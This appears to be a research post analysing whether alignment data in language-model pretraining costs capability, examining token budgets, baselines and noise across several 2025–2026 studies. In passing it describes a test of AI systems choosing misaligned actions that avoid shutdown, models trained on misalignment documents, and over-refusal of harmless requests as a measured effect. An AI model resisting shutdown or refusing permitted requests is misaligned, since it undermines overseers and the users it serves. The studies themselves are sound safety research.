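The model with safety data from the beginning scored 1.1 points higher than the model with none, so again the safety data did not reduce capability. Sam and colleagues attribute this to efficient learning from high-quality synthetic text. They may be right, but the choice of baseline also matters. The safety data replaced further safe-only text, and the baseline model's corpus had already had its harmful pages removed. Rewritten versions of those pages would restore information that the baseline lacked. No model in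 the experiment trained on the raw corpus, so the result doesn't show how the safety data would affect capability for a developer who now trains on unfiltered text.

TriviaQA accounts for 84% of the gap between the 0% and 100% models, and without it the two averages differ by only 0.2 points. The TriviaQA scores need some caution, because SafeLM's fully treated model, which should closely resemble the 0% model, scored 33.3% in the earlier paper, compared with 12.7% here. A difference that large suggests the teams ran the test differently. Sam and colleagues gave the models no example questions, and without examples a model can have learned the answer but fail to give it in the short form the test requires. The dialogues in the safety data may have taught the models more about how to answer questions than about facts.

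Both papers compare safe-only text with the full set of interventions, which allows a rough check of how repeatable such results are. On the seven benchmarks they share, the model trained with all the interventions leads by 0.1 points in the SafeLM paper and 1.1 points in the later one. On TriviaQA and GSM8K, safe-only text did better in the SafeLM paper but worse in the later one. The recipes may differ in ways the papers don't describe, but gaps of about a point between single runs are weak evidence that the interventions either hurt or help capability.

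The amount of safety data also varied, because a model that starts on it later sees less of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that quantity alone can't explain the safety results because models with more safety data weren't consistently safer. Under standard sampling, for instance, base models that started at 20% or 60% resisted attacks better than the one that started at 0%. This argument doesn't apply to capability, where the first three averages fall steadily as the amount of safety data falls. Separating timing from quantity would require giving every model the same number of safety tokens and changing only when they arrive.

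A model may also learn to refuse harmless requests, which capability benchmarks don't measure. Sam and colleagues also found no penalty here for starting safety data early under standard sampling. Models that received it from 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining complied with ordinary requests slightly more often. Refusals rose modestly with a decoding method that avoids text the model associates with the warning marker. That increase comes from how a developer runs the model, so it would probably be about the same whether the safety data replaced other training tokens or was added to them.

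More recently, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained models of the same size on 100 billion tokens each. They included both an unfiltered and a filtered baseline, so their comparison does not lack a raw-text model.

### Which tokens give way

The displacement cost can also vary greatly depending on which domain the tokens are removed from. For example, a developer might have a corpus of 400 billion tokens of web text, 60 billion of code and 40 billion of mathematics, and need to remove 10 billion to make room for alignment data. The table gives rough estimates for this case, on the assumptions that the model learns each domain only from that domain's tokens and that the data term in the loss falls with the exponent of the refitted Chinchilla law.

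| Source of the 10 billion tokens | Share of the domain removed | Rise in the domain's data term |
|---|---|---|
| All domains in proportion | 2% of each | 0.7% |
| Web text only | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Code only | 17% | 7% |
| Mathematics only | 25% | 11% |

Making the whole cut in web text does little more harm than a proportional cut, because there is so much web text. Making it in mathematics has fifteen times the effect on that domain, even though every row has the same total number of tokens and the same amount of alignment data. In reality, training on one domain also improves performance in others, so web text would make up for some of the missing mathematics, and a cut in mathematics would do some damage elsewhere.

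Research on code gives an idea of how much the data mixture can affect capabilities. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at Cohere trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters with different amounts of code in the mixture. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), all of Aryabumi and colleagues' recipes kept the total volume of data fixed, so more code meant less of something else. Compared with training on text alone, they found that including code improved natural language reasoning by up to 8.2%, world knowledge by up to 4.2% and performance on coding tasks by a factor of up to 12. These are relative gains, and each is the largest they found, so they may not all come from the same mixture.

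The same figures suggest that removing all the code would reverse the twelvefold gain, lowering the coding score by 92%, while reasoning would fall by about 8% and world knowledge by 4%. A study that took its tokens from code and tested only reading and general knowledge would therefore find a small loss and miss nearly all of the actual one. SafeLM's corpus included programming questions and answers, but none of its nine benchmarks tests programming. If the alignment data displaced any of that text, the effect on coding is unknown.

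The same swap can also raise scores on some tests and lower them on others, as the SafeLM results on Winogrande and GSM8K show. Mixed results are expected if domains conflict, as Ye and colleagues found for code and prose. A benchmark average therefore depends partly on how many tests of each kind it includes. If the SafeLM suite had included three math tests, all with the same score changes as GSM8K, the average change from the raw baseline to the fully treated model would have been a loss of about 0.3 points instead of a gain of 0.1.

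If researchers make room for alignment data by removing the text that seems least valuable, the model may improve simply because that text was holding it back. The improvement would then be wrongly attributed to the alignment data. Similarly, the filtered models of Tice and colleagues differ from an unfiltered baseline in more than their alignment data, because they were also trained without ordinary text about AI.

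### Loss of the old text or harm from the new

A fixed-budget comparison measures the combined effect of removing the original text and adding alignment data. A two-point capability loss could therefore come entirely from removing the original text or entirely from adding the alignment data. A measured loss of zero could also result from a loss and an equal gain. If the removed text was valuable, a developer should replace different text or train for longer. If the alignment data is harmful, neither change will remove the cause, and the developer needs better alignment data or less of it.

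SafeLM's intermediate models help a little, because one of them was trained without the harmful pages or any alignment data. That step lowered the score on GSM8K by 1.3 points and on TriviaQA by 0.6, and barely changed the average. But the run still had to reach 600 billion tokens, so more safe text replaced the harmful pages. The next step then replaced some of that safe text with the rewritten text. Each row of the table therefore differs from the one above it by both a removal and an addition. The drop of 3.0 points on GSM8K after the team added refusals and moral instruction could come from learning the style of those texts, from having less of the earlier mixture, or from chance.

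Training a third model on fewer tokens would separate the effect of removing ordinary text from the effect of adding alignment data. Suppose the baseline is trained on 600 billion ordinary tokens, and the treated model on 540 billion ordinary tokens plus 60 billion tokens of alignment data. The third model would be trained on only the 540 billion ordinary tokens. Comparing it with the baseline would measure the effect of the missing text, and comparing it with the treated model would measure the effect of the alignment data. The researchers would have to train the third model separately, with a learning rate that falls to its final value at 540 billion tokens. If they stopped the baseline run early instead, its learning rate would still be too high, and the comparison would overstate the effect of the missing text.

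Even then, the alignment data would differ from the text it replaced in moral content and also because it is synthetic, often simpler in style, and more repetitive in subject. A fourth model could receive 60 billion tokens of synthetic stories and dialogues on neutral subjects, written by the same language model that wrote the alignment data. If its mathematics scores fell as much as the treated model's, the moral content would probably not be the cause.

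## Experiments that add tokens to an unchanged corpus

Adding alignment data to an unchanged corpus displaces none of the original text, but the model with alignment data has usually trained for longer than its baseline. In the clearest deliberate use of this design, the added text was of a kind that most developers try to keep out of pretraining data.

### Adding 4chan posts to clean web text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify later. They suspected that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, mixed with unrelated concepts, so that suppressing it damages other abilities. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus cleaned of most toxic pages, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts are alignment data only indirectly,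 because the team added them to make the model easier to control, not to give it examples to follow.

All six versions had the same amount of C4 text, while the share of 4chan posts rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five points and total tokens rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion. (The figures don't quite fit together, because the extra 5.6 billion tokens are only 22% of 25.7 billion.) The team trained each version twice with different random seeds. They held the clean data constant so that no harm could come from having less of it, which means they measured an addition tax.

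Before any detoxification, including 10% 4chan posts in the training mix raised the average toxicity score on the ToxiGen prompts from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. The team then steered the models during generation by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. Weak steering lowered the score to 16.3 for the model trained with 4chan posts, but only to 36.3 for the model trained without them.

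Steering also reduces capability, which the team measured as loss on web text. Strong steering lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score to 19.8 but raised its loss from 2.60 to 2.88 nats. Under weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than that, with a loss of only 2.65. The advantage was much smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the clean model scored 13.3 under strong steering, at a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model scored 14.3 under medium steering, at a loss of 2.85.

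The capability results before steering are mixed. The table gives MMLU accuracy for checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens, the average of eight other benchmarks, and the loss on web text after supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues reported this loss for shares up to 20%.

| Share of 4chan posts | MMLU at equal token counts (%) | Average of eight benchmarks (%) | Loss on web text after fine-tuning (nats) |
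|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2 | 52 | 2.68 |
| 5% | 31.5 | 52 | 2.69 |
| 10% | 32.1 | 51 | 2.71 |
| 15% | 32.4 | 51 | 2.73 |
| 20% | 32.8 | 52 | 2.75 |
| 25% | 31.4 | 51 | not reported |

Adding 4chan posts appears to help slightly when measured by MMLU, to have no effect when measured by the eight benchmarks, and to do harm when measured by loss. The posts also raise the loss of the base models, but by less, from 2.60 for the clean model to 2.62 with 10% 4chan posts.

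That increase is informative because the 4chan model had trained for longer. If its roughly 2.2 billion extra tokens had been as useful as C4 text, the refitted Chinchilla law would predict that the loss would fall by about 0.013 nats. It rose by 0.02 instead, which implies that a 4chan token was worth about −1 ordinary token for predicting web text. Because the reported losses are rounded, the value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.8. Dai and Zheng's theory, in which domains compete for a model's limited capacity, predicts this kind of harm even when no ordinary text is removed.

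### What a longer clean run would have shown

The model trained on the most 4chan posts had 28% more training tokens than the clean model, so its final scores reflect both the posts and the longer training.

A length-matched control would have been a model trained on 25.7 billion tokens of C4 alone. Suppose the final 4chan model beat the 20.1-billion-token baseline by one point. If the longer C4 run also gained one point, the posts were about as useful as more web text. If it gained nothing, the improvement came from the posts rather than from longer training. If it gained two points, a developer with enough compute for the longer run would have done better to add more C4 instead of the posts. The control was feasible, since C4 is many times larger than 20 billion tokens and each run took under 12 hours on 16 H100 chips.

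The MMLU scores partly fill this gap. At equal token counts, the 20% model had seen only four fifths as much C4 text as the clean model, so this comparison holds the token budget fixed. The 20% model still scored 1.6 points higher, which longer training can't explain. If the learning rate fell over the full length of each run, the 20% model's checkpoint was also at a disadvantage because it came from partway through a longer run, which would make the gain slightly more impressive.

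But the evidence for a gain is not strong. All the MMLU scores are within eight points of guessing. The score also fell by 1.4 points between 20% and 25% 4chan posts, nearly as much as it had risen over the previous four steps. Either the benefit disappears at that point, or scores vary by about a point for reasons unrelated to the posts. The MMLU table omits the spread between the two seeds, which would help to decide between these explanations.

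### Reflections that take the place of padding

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added much less text and did it without lengthening the main run. They had a language model write short first-person reflections on web documents from the viewpoint of an assistant with good values, guided by a constitution of 35 articles. For a page selling a miracle cure to worried parents, a reflection might run (this one is invented):

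> This page appeals to a parent's fear and gives no evidence. I would say plainly what the studies found and leave the decision to the family, in line with article 3.4.

The team inserted one reflection at a random point in each of 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. Roughly half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the rest from a random sample of other documents. The reflections average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion, or 0.55% of the mix for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues added 1%.

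The total stayed at 500 billion tokens for the model that received reflections from the start. All the models trained on windows of 2,048 tokens. The team normally packed several documents into a window, but gave each document chosen for a reflection its own window. They cut these documents off at 1,920 tokens to leave room for a reflection of up to 128 tokens. They filled the rest of the window with padding, blank tokens that the model isn't trained to predict. The baseline, Vanilla, used the same windows and documents without the reflections.

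The reflections therefore replaced padding rather than ordinary text. Both models ran for 254,313 steps on equally large batches, so the comparison has a fixed compute budget. It is also an added-token comparison, because both models trained on the same ordinary text and one also trained on reflections. The design avoids both the displacement of ordinary text in the SafeLM experiments and the longer training in the 4chan experiments.

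Minder and colleagues also made sure that the model predicted each document from exactly the same context as Vanilla did. The model could not use a reflection when predicting the rest of the document, and the later tokens kept the position numbers they would have had without the reflection.

Adding reflections from the start of pretraining left general capabilities broadly unchanged at both scales tested (1.7 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens, and 3 billion with 500 billion). Tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics showed this both before and after post-training. At the larger scale, the model trained with reflections chose the risky option in dilemmas about AI behaviour 18 percentage points less often than the Vanilla model after the same post-training.

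The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that adding 2.7 billion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.0002 nats, even if they were as useful as ordinary text. No benchmark could detect that, so the amount of added text hardly matters here. The capability results therefore test whether the content of the reflections does harm, and they show no sign of large harm. Small harm could have gone undetected, because the team's confidence intervals cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. As with SafeLM, none of the capability benchmarks tests programming.

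The padding may reduce capability more than the reflections do. About a fifth of the windows held a single document, with an average length of 1,041 tokens, so they were roughly half empty. By that count, about 48 billion of the 500 billion tokens were padding. Packing every window would fit 48 billion more tokens of ordinary text into the same compute. By the Chinchilla law, this would lower the loss by about 0.004 nats, twenty times the effect estimated for the reflections. The comparison with Vanilla can't show the effect of padding because Vanilla has the same padding. Better packing could presumably remove most of it.

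### Tokens processed and tokens predicted

The figure of "500 billion tokens" can be misleading because it includes padding. It counts every token the model processes, which is the number of steps times the 960 windows in a batch times the 2,048 tokens in a window. The team's Hugging Face model page, dlab-spp's *t0-3b-base*, counts "tokens seen" the same way. Compute depends on this number because the hardware does nearly the same arithmetic for padding as for text. What a model learns depends more on the loss-carrying tokens, the ones it is trained to predict.

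The two counts differ even more for the filtered baseline. Minder and colleagues left the documents flagged as harmful in the training batches but removed the loss from all their tokens. dlab-spp describes its smaller filtered model, *filtered-1.7b-base*, in the same way. The model still processes these documents, but each has its own window with no loss in it, so it doesn't affect the parameters. Training uses the same compute as Vanilla, but the model learns as if the team had deleted the documents and trained on fewer tokens.

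This makes the filtered baseline a cleaner test of removal than SafeLM's, which replaced the removed pages with other safe text. It is close to the third model suggested earlier, trained on less ordinary text with nothing put back. The removed text was also mostly harmless. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to check documents with the worst harmfulness score, and it classified 61% of them as benign, including source code and safety data sheets. Filtering removed about 25 billion tokens, and the filtered model's general capabilities remained similar to Vanilla's. This is unsurprising, because the predicted rise in loss is only about 0.002 nats.

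Other tokens carry no loss but still affect what the model learns. In one variant, the team trained a model without reflections up to the last part of pretraining and then introduced them in midtraining. To give each reflection its context, they reused documents the model had already trained on, but applied the loss only to the reflections. The model still had to use the documents to predict the reflections, which can change how it processes similar text.

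The extra context made the run longer. dlab-spp's *mt-3b-base* gives the branching point as step 225,000, followed by 72,895 steps of midtraining. The total is 297,895 steps and 586 billion processed tokens, 17% more than Vanilla. dlab-spp's *t0-mt-3b-base* lists a midtraining stage of the same length for another variant, which had reflections both from the start and in midtraining.

The table gives estimated token counts, in billions, for all five models with 3 billion parameters. The estimates are based on the step counts, the share of windows with a single document and the average document length. The 2.7 billion tokens of reflections cover all 51.4 million chosen documents, but at the stated mixing ratio a run processes only about 47 million of them, so the table uses 2.5 billion tokens.

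| Model | Processed, including padding | Text processed | Loss-carrying | New text compared with Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 500 | 452 | 452 | 0 |
| Filtered | 500 | 452 | 427 | 0 |
| Reflections from the start | 500 | 455 | 455 | 2.5 |
| Reflections in midtraining only | 586 | 498 | 455 | 2.5 |
| Reflections at both times | 586 | 501 | 457 | 2.5 |

Midtraining adds 86 billion processed tokens. However, the model with reflections only in midtraining had fewer than 3 billion more loss-carrying tokens than Vanilla, and as many as the model that had reflections from the start. A researcher would have to give Vanilla another 86 billion processed tokens to match the baseline on compute, but fewer than 3 billion to match it on the amount of text each model had learned to predict.

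The last column counts unique text. The model with reflections at both times trained on most of them twice, so its loss-carrying total is higher even though it has no more new text. The ordinary corpus also contains repeats, because the team kept the practice of including favoured documents two to seven times, so Vanilla has fewer than 452 billion unique tokens. Each copy of a chosen document received its own reflection, so copies of the same document have different reflections.

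*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that ten passes over a heavily filtered web corpus can produce a better model than one pass over the corpus it was filtered from, which is ten times larger, so the total number of training tokens is the same. A baseline with extra passes over good text may therefore be a more demanding control than one with new text of lower quality.

### The small drop after midtraining

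Minder and colleagues saw a small drop in capability in the two variants with midtraining at the larger model scale, but not in the smaller models. They suggest that the drop may be random, or that the desired persona took up capacity that would otherwise have held factual knowledge. For comparison, changing the post-training data moved a model's average capability score by up to 1.6 points.

The capacity explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of the model with reflections from the start, which did not lose capability. That model also had to learn the persona, and its better results on the constitution and the dilemmas suggest that it learned more of it than the model with reflections only in midtraining. If the persona crowded out knowledge, its capability should have dropped too. The smaller models also showed no drop, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation. They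 trained on about 59 tokens per parameter, compared with 167 for the larger ones, so there may have been less competition for their capacity.

Differences in the final stage could also have reduced capability slightly, whatever the reflections were about. In Vanilla, the learning rate fell to zero over the last 25,431 steps, whereas in the midtraining variants it fell over 72,895. Most windows in the longer stage also seem to have contributed loss from only one short reflection each.

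The paper is not entirely clear about how much ordinary text these models were trained to predict near the end. According to the main text, the variant with reflections only in midtraining was trained to predict exactly the same tokens as the one with reflections from the start. But an appendix describes a final stage in which the model was trained to predict only the reflections. In that case, it would have missed training on about 52 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the drop could be partly due to the reflections displacing that text.

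The step counts support the main text, so the midtraining variants probably did finish the ordinary text, with the chosen documents repeated among it. At step 225,000, the original run had 29,313 steps left. Repeating the chosen documents from the first 225,000 steps, one per window, would take about 43,600 more. The total, roughly 72,900, is almost exactly the length of the midtraining stage. The same calculation works for the smaller models if they branched off at step 45,000.

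Another control, replacing the reflections with short document summaries, could show whether the reflections' content affects capability. Minder and colleagues trained a model this way at the smaller scale, and it followed the constitution about as well as Vanilla did. If they used summaries in the longer midtraining stage at 3 billion parameters and capability still dropped, the cause would probably be the schedule or the format. If capability dropped only with the reflections, across several runs, that would be evidence of an alignment tax from their content.

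## The 2026 alignment pretraining study, arm by arm

SafeLM and the models trained on reflections lost little or no capability on average. Tice and colleagues report that their models with alignment data scored 2 to 4 points lower on capability tests than a baseline without it, although this data made up only about 1% of the tokens. They published capability scores for eleven of their models, and the token accounting differs between designs.

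### The models and the main result

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered English web corpus. Midtraining used another 50 billion: 25 billion tokens of long DCLM documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality mixture called ClimbMix, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions, which taught the models the format of the tests.

The misalignment test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a high-stakes situation and offers an AI two actions, one of which is misaligned but useful to the AI, for example because it avoids shutdown. The team generated alignment documents for the scenarios in the 2,671 questions that were based on articles and podcasts, but not for those in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

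The baseline chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions, and the model with alignment data throughout training chose it on 9%. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model with alignment data had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. After post-training, with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with alignment data.

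When the team circulated an early draft, one reader guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The team's results with fiction are consistent with that. In midtraining, they tried two sets of stories about virtuous AI systems and characters, one with 881 million tokens and the other with 346 million. Both reduced misalignment far less than the scenario documents did. The team suggests another reason for the smaller effect, that most of the tokens in stories are about plot and scenery. They published no capability scores for the models trained on fiction.

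### What each model trained on

The unfiltered baseline began as a model that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained for *Deep Ignorance*, a study of removing text about dangerous biology. Tice and colleagues took the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens and ran their own midtraining on it.

For the filtered baseline, the researchers used a keyword list to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human minds. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens. They replaced the removed text by repeating randomly drawn documents from the remaining web text until the total was back at 500 billion tokens. The filtered and unfiltered baselines therefore have equal token budgets.

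The table gives the tokens for each design, in billions, with synthetic tokens after the plus sign as the team lists them.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Continued training | Total if synthetic tokens are extra | Total if they replace others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 500 | 50 | none | 550 | 550 |
| Filtered baseline | 500 (453.5 unique) | 50 (46.6 unique) | none | 550 | 550 |
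| Alignment data throughout | 500 + 5 | 50 + 0.5 | none | 555.5 | 550 |
| Alignment data in midtraining | 500 | 50 + 0.5 | none | 550.5 | 550 |
| Alignment data in continued training | 500 | 50 | 0.5 replay + 0.5 | 551 | 551 |

The other six of the eleven models repeat the last three designs with different data. Three received misalignment data, similar documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action. The other three received alignment data on top of the filtered corpus. In the early draft, the only model with alignment data was built on filtered text. Several readers asked for alignment data on unfiltered text, and the published study includes such models.

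The token accounting is clear only for the continued-training models. Each is a finished baseline trained on 1 billion more tokens, half synthetic and half replayed from midtraining. This is an added-token comparison, but it lacks a length-matched control, which would have been a baseline trained on 1 billion more tokens of replay alone.

### Extra tokens or replaced ones

For the models with synthetic data in pretraining or midtraining, the paper can be read as saying either that this data was added to the ordinary tokens or that it replaced some of them. The list of models describes 5 billion synthetic tokens on top of 500 billion ordinary ones, which suggests addition. The list of hyperparameters gives 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining, with no exception for the models that received synthetic data, which suggests replacement. The team describes the synthetic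 data as about 1% of the tokens, which fits both readings, since 5 billion is 1.00% of 500 billion and 0.99% of 505 billion.

The released model cards don't resolve this. The card for Geodesic Research's *sfm_unfiltered_cpt_alignment_upsampled_base*, one of the continued-training models, repeats the "500B + 5B" entry but also describes the pretraining and midtraining setups as identical apart from the AI content, which would rule out a longer run.

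A fixed run length seems somewhat more likely. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same total of 550 billion tokens, and Tice and colleagues kept the same training settings except for the midtraining data and a longer context window. Training software also usually sets the number of steps separately from the mix of datasets, so giving a new dataset a weight of 1% doesn't lengthen a run unless someone also raises the number of steps. The step count in the training logs would show whether the length was fixed. At 4,194,304 tokens per step, 500 billion tokens take about 119,200 steps and 505 billion take about 120,400.

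If the runs had a fixed length, the synthetic tokens replaced other text, and the study measured a replacement tax. If the synthetic tokens were extra, it measured an addition tax, and the treated model did worse even though it lost no text and trained 1% longer.

The size of the tax hardly depends on which reading is right. The two taxes differ by the value of about 1% of the ordinary text, which is 0.0004 nats of loss under the refitted Chinchilla law. If doubling the training text from 250 to 500 billion tokens raised a model's average benchmark score by five points, going from 495 to 500 billion, or 0.0145 of a doubling, would add about 0.07 points.

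### Where the points went

After post-training, the team measured capability on seven benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), IFEval (following instructions), PopQA (factual recall) and CUTE (manipulating the letters in words). The table gives all eleven models' scores in percent. The published averages are rounded to whole points, so the last column gives averages recomputed from the seven scores.

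| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49.3 |
| Alignment, throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 44.7 |
| Alignment, midtraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47.1 |
| Alignment, continued | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47.4 |
| Misalignment, throughout | 51 | 80 | 37 | 54 | 65 | 9 | 26 | 46.0 |
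| Misalignment, midtraining | 53 | 84 | 36 | 58 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 47.9 |
| Misalignment, continued | 52 | 85 | 38 | 63 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 48.9 |
| Filtered baseline | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 47.9 |
| Filtered + alignment, throughout | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 46.7 |
| Filtered + alignment, midtraining | 52 | 79 | 34 | 69 | 64 | 9 | 32 | 48.4 |
| Filtered + alignment, continued | 52 | 79 | 36 | 64 | 63 | 9 | 31 | 47.7 |

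The largest drop in average capability score is about 4.6 points. The paper reports "at most 4" because it subtracts rounded averages. Adding the alignment data late lowered the average by about 2 points. In the model with alignment data throughout, ARC Easy and PIQA scores fell by 11 points each, together accounting for about 70% of its loss.

Missing text can't explain a drop of 4.6 points. Even if the synthetic data replaced ordinary text, the loss estimated above would be only 0.07 points, less than a sixtieth of the drop. On the same assumption about doubling, a developer would have to remove nearly half the corpus to lose 4.6 points.

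Nothing in the paper suggests that the team made room for the 0.5 billion synthetic tokens by cutting only multiple-choice questions. Midtraining had just 1 billion tokens of these questions, so such a cut would have halved the model's practice with the format at that stage. The team also used the multiple-choice data again in post-training.

The remaining explanations are harm from the synthetic data and chance. The misalignment models help to separate the effect of the documents' moral content from the effect of everything else about them. They received the same amount of synthetic text, from the same generators and covering the same scenarios, but with the opposite choice at the end. With misalignment data throughout, the average still fell by 3.3 points, so most of the loss doesn't seem to come from teaching good behaviour in particular.

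The alignment and misalignment models had nearly the same PIQA scores: 55 and 54 with data throughout training, 58 and 58 with data in midtraining, and 63 and 63 with data in continued training. The baseline scored 66. Chance would not usually produce such close scores in all three pairs, so the style or subject of the synthetic documents may have hurt performance somewhat, and more so when the model saw more of them.

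The filtered models are evidence against the idea that alignment documents damage physical reasoning. They received alignment data in the same three positions and scored 66, 69 and 64 on PIQA, compared with 65 for the filtered baseline. If alignment documents damaged physical reasoning, they should have done so on the filtered corpus too. With alignment data throughout, the average over all seven tests fell by only 1.1 points. That loss comes entirely from GSM8K, which dropped from 35 to 24, while the average of the other six tests rose slightly. It is hard to see why removing text about AI would move the damage from physical reasoning to school mathematics.

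MMLU scores fell from 53 to 47 in both unfiltered models with late alignment data, though Tice and colleagues describe MMLU as largely consistent across the models. Their description does fit the model with alignment data throughout. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the choice of questions can't account for a six-point gap. The loss was again almost absent on the filtered corpus, where scores fell by one point.

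Filtering alone lowered the average by 1.4 points, and half of that drop came from CUTE. Filtering may also have weakened abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. Readers of the draft worried that a model trained without text about AI would lack the context to recognise what makes an AI's action good or bad. A member of the team agreed that such models would probably understand AI much less well, which would matter if people wanted to use them for alignment research or policy advice.

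On these figures, continued training gave the best trade-off between alignment and capability on the unfiltered corpus. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model made misaligned choices 9% of the time, the same as with alignment data throughout, but it lost less than half as much capability and used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The misalignment version of continued training serves as a rough length-matched control. It had the same extra steps, replay and rise in the learning rate, and it lost only 0.4 points, so the additional training itself did little harm to capability.

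### The team's explanations

Tice and colleagues suggest that the loss may come from changing a well-tuned data mixture. DCLM's creators chose its text partly by how well models trained on it did on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so text chosen for another purpose might lower those scores. This would explain why alignment and misalignment data had similar effects.

But filtering changed the mixture far more, removing over 9% of the DCLM text, and it lowered ARC Easy by only two points and PIQA by one. Adding the same unoptimised alignment documents to the filtered corpus then raised both scores slightly. The explanation may account for a small part of the loss, but probably not for two 11-point drops.

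The team's other suggestion is that the models with synthetic data throughout saw their training data in a new order. A different order can produce a somewhat different model even when the text is the same. The natural control is a second unfiltered baseline, pretrained from scratch in a new order without synthetic data. Without one, the comparison depends on a single baseline taken from another project.

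The midtraining and continued-training models started from that baseline's checkpoints, so a new order in pretraining can't have caused their losses. They must come from the later stages, including post-training, or from the tests.

### How much two identical recipes can differ

Seed noise is the variation between runs with different random starting points. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) published the best measurement of it at a similar scale in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial parameters. At the end of training, the standard deviation between runs was 0.39 points on PIQA, 0.49 on MMLU, 0.52 on GSM8K and 0.87 on the harder version of ARC.

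By that standard, the losses are far too large to be chance. The difference between two runs on PIQA would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, and the drop was 11 points. If each of the seven benchmarks varied independently by 0.6 points, the averages of two runs would typically differ by about 0.3 points.

But these figures probably understate the noise in the alignment study. Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed and tested the models before any post-training. Their models solved only 4% of the GSM8K problems, which left less room for variation than a score of 35% would. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) changed both the initial parameters and the data order of 3-billion-parameter models. Over three runs, the baseline's score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points, and the treatment's measured effect ranged from −0.3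 to +0.9.

Post-training can add more random variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed, yet their scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points that the choice of 1,000 test questions would produce. Those runs trained a small set of added parameters for a task in another language, so the figure may not apply here. If it did, an 11-point drop on a single benchmark would be only slightly larger than chance could produce.

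The format of the questions matters too. Llama 2 7B scored 65 on PIQA in the alignment study, while Madaan and colleagues' models, which have the same architecture and trained on about a tenth as much text, averaged 77. The two teams must have run the test differently, and the alignment study's version seems to depend more on how well a model handles the format. Guessing gives 50, so the model that scored 55 may have known nearly as much about physical objects as the baseline but been worse at giving the answer in the required form.

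Madaan and colleagues found a related problem with MMLU. Their models scored close to chance when they had to answer with a letter. Comparing the probabilities the models assigned to each full answer instead gave higher scores and reduced the seed noise from 0.49 points to 0.12. Tice and colleagues released their models, so anyone could score the base models this way on ARC Easy and PIQA without training anything. If the 11-point drops disappeared, that would suggest they were mostly due to the answer format.

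The standard deviation of the eleven averages, 1.3 points, gives another rough estimate of the noise. It would reflect only chance if neither the synthetic data nor the filtering had any effect. This estimate is several times larger than the one from seed noise in base models, and it is probably too high, because some of the treatments may have had real effects.

The unfiltered baseline has the highest average of the eleven models. The highest score in a group is often a little too high by chance, and any such error in this one run inflates every tax measured against it. If the baseline's true average were one point lower, the largest tax would be 3.6 points and the taxes for the two late arms would be about 1 point.

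There is still some sign of a real loss. The three models with synthetic data throughout have the three lowest averages of the eleven. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 165, though this is weaker evidence than if the pattern had been predicted before seeing the results. The three models scored 4.6, 3.3 and 1.1 points below their respective baselines, and the losses were on different tests. A modest harm from the synthetic text plus a good deal of noise would fit these figures better than a consistent four-point loss or no loss.

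The number of runs needed to detect the tax depends heavily on the noise. If the standard deviation is 1.3 points, a team would need about seven runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point tax, and over a hundred for a half-point tax. If the standard deviation is 0.23 points, as the assumption of 0.6 points per benchmark implies, four or five runs of each would give the same chance of detecting a half-point tax.

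Some estimates of the noise take much less compute than full runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much scores vary over the last few checkpoints of a single run. Tice and colleagues could test capability on the checkpoints they saved every 2,000 steps during midtraining and used to track misalignment, but this would miss the noise from initial parameters and data order. They could also repeat only the post-training from the same base model with several seeds. The main stage of post-training used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. The spread in scores would show how much of a two-point loss could come from post-training alone.

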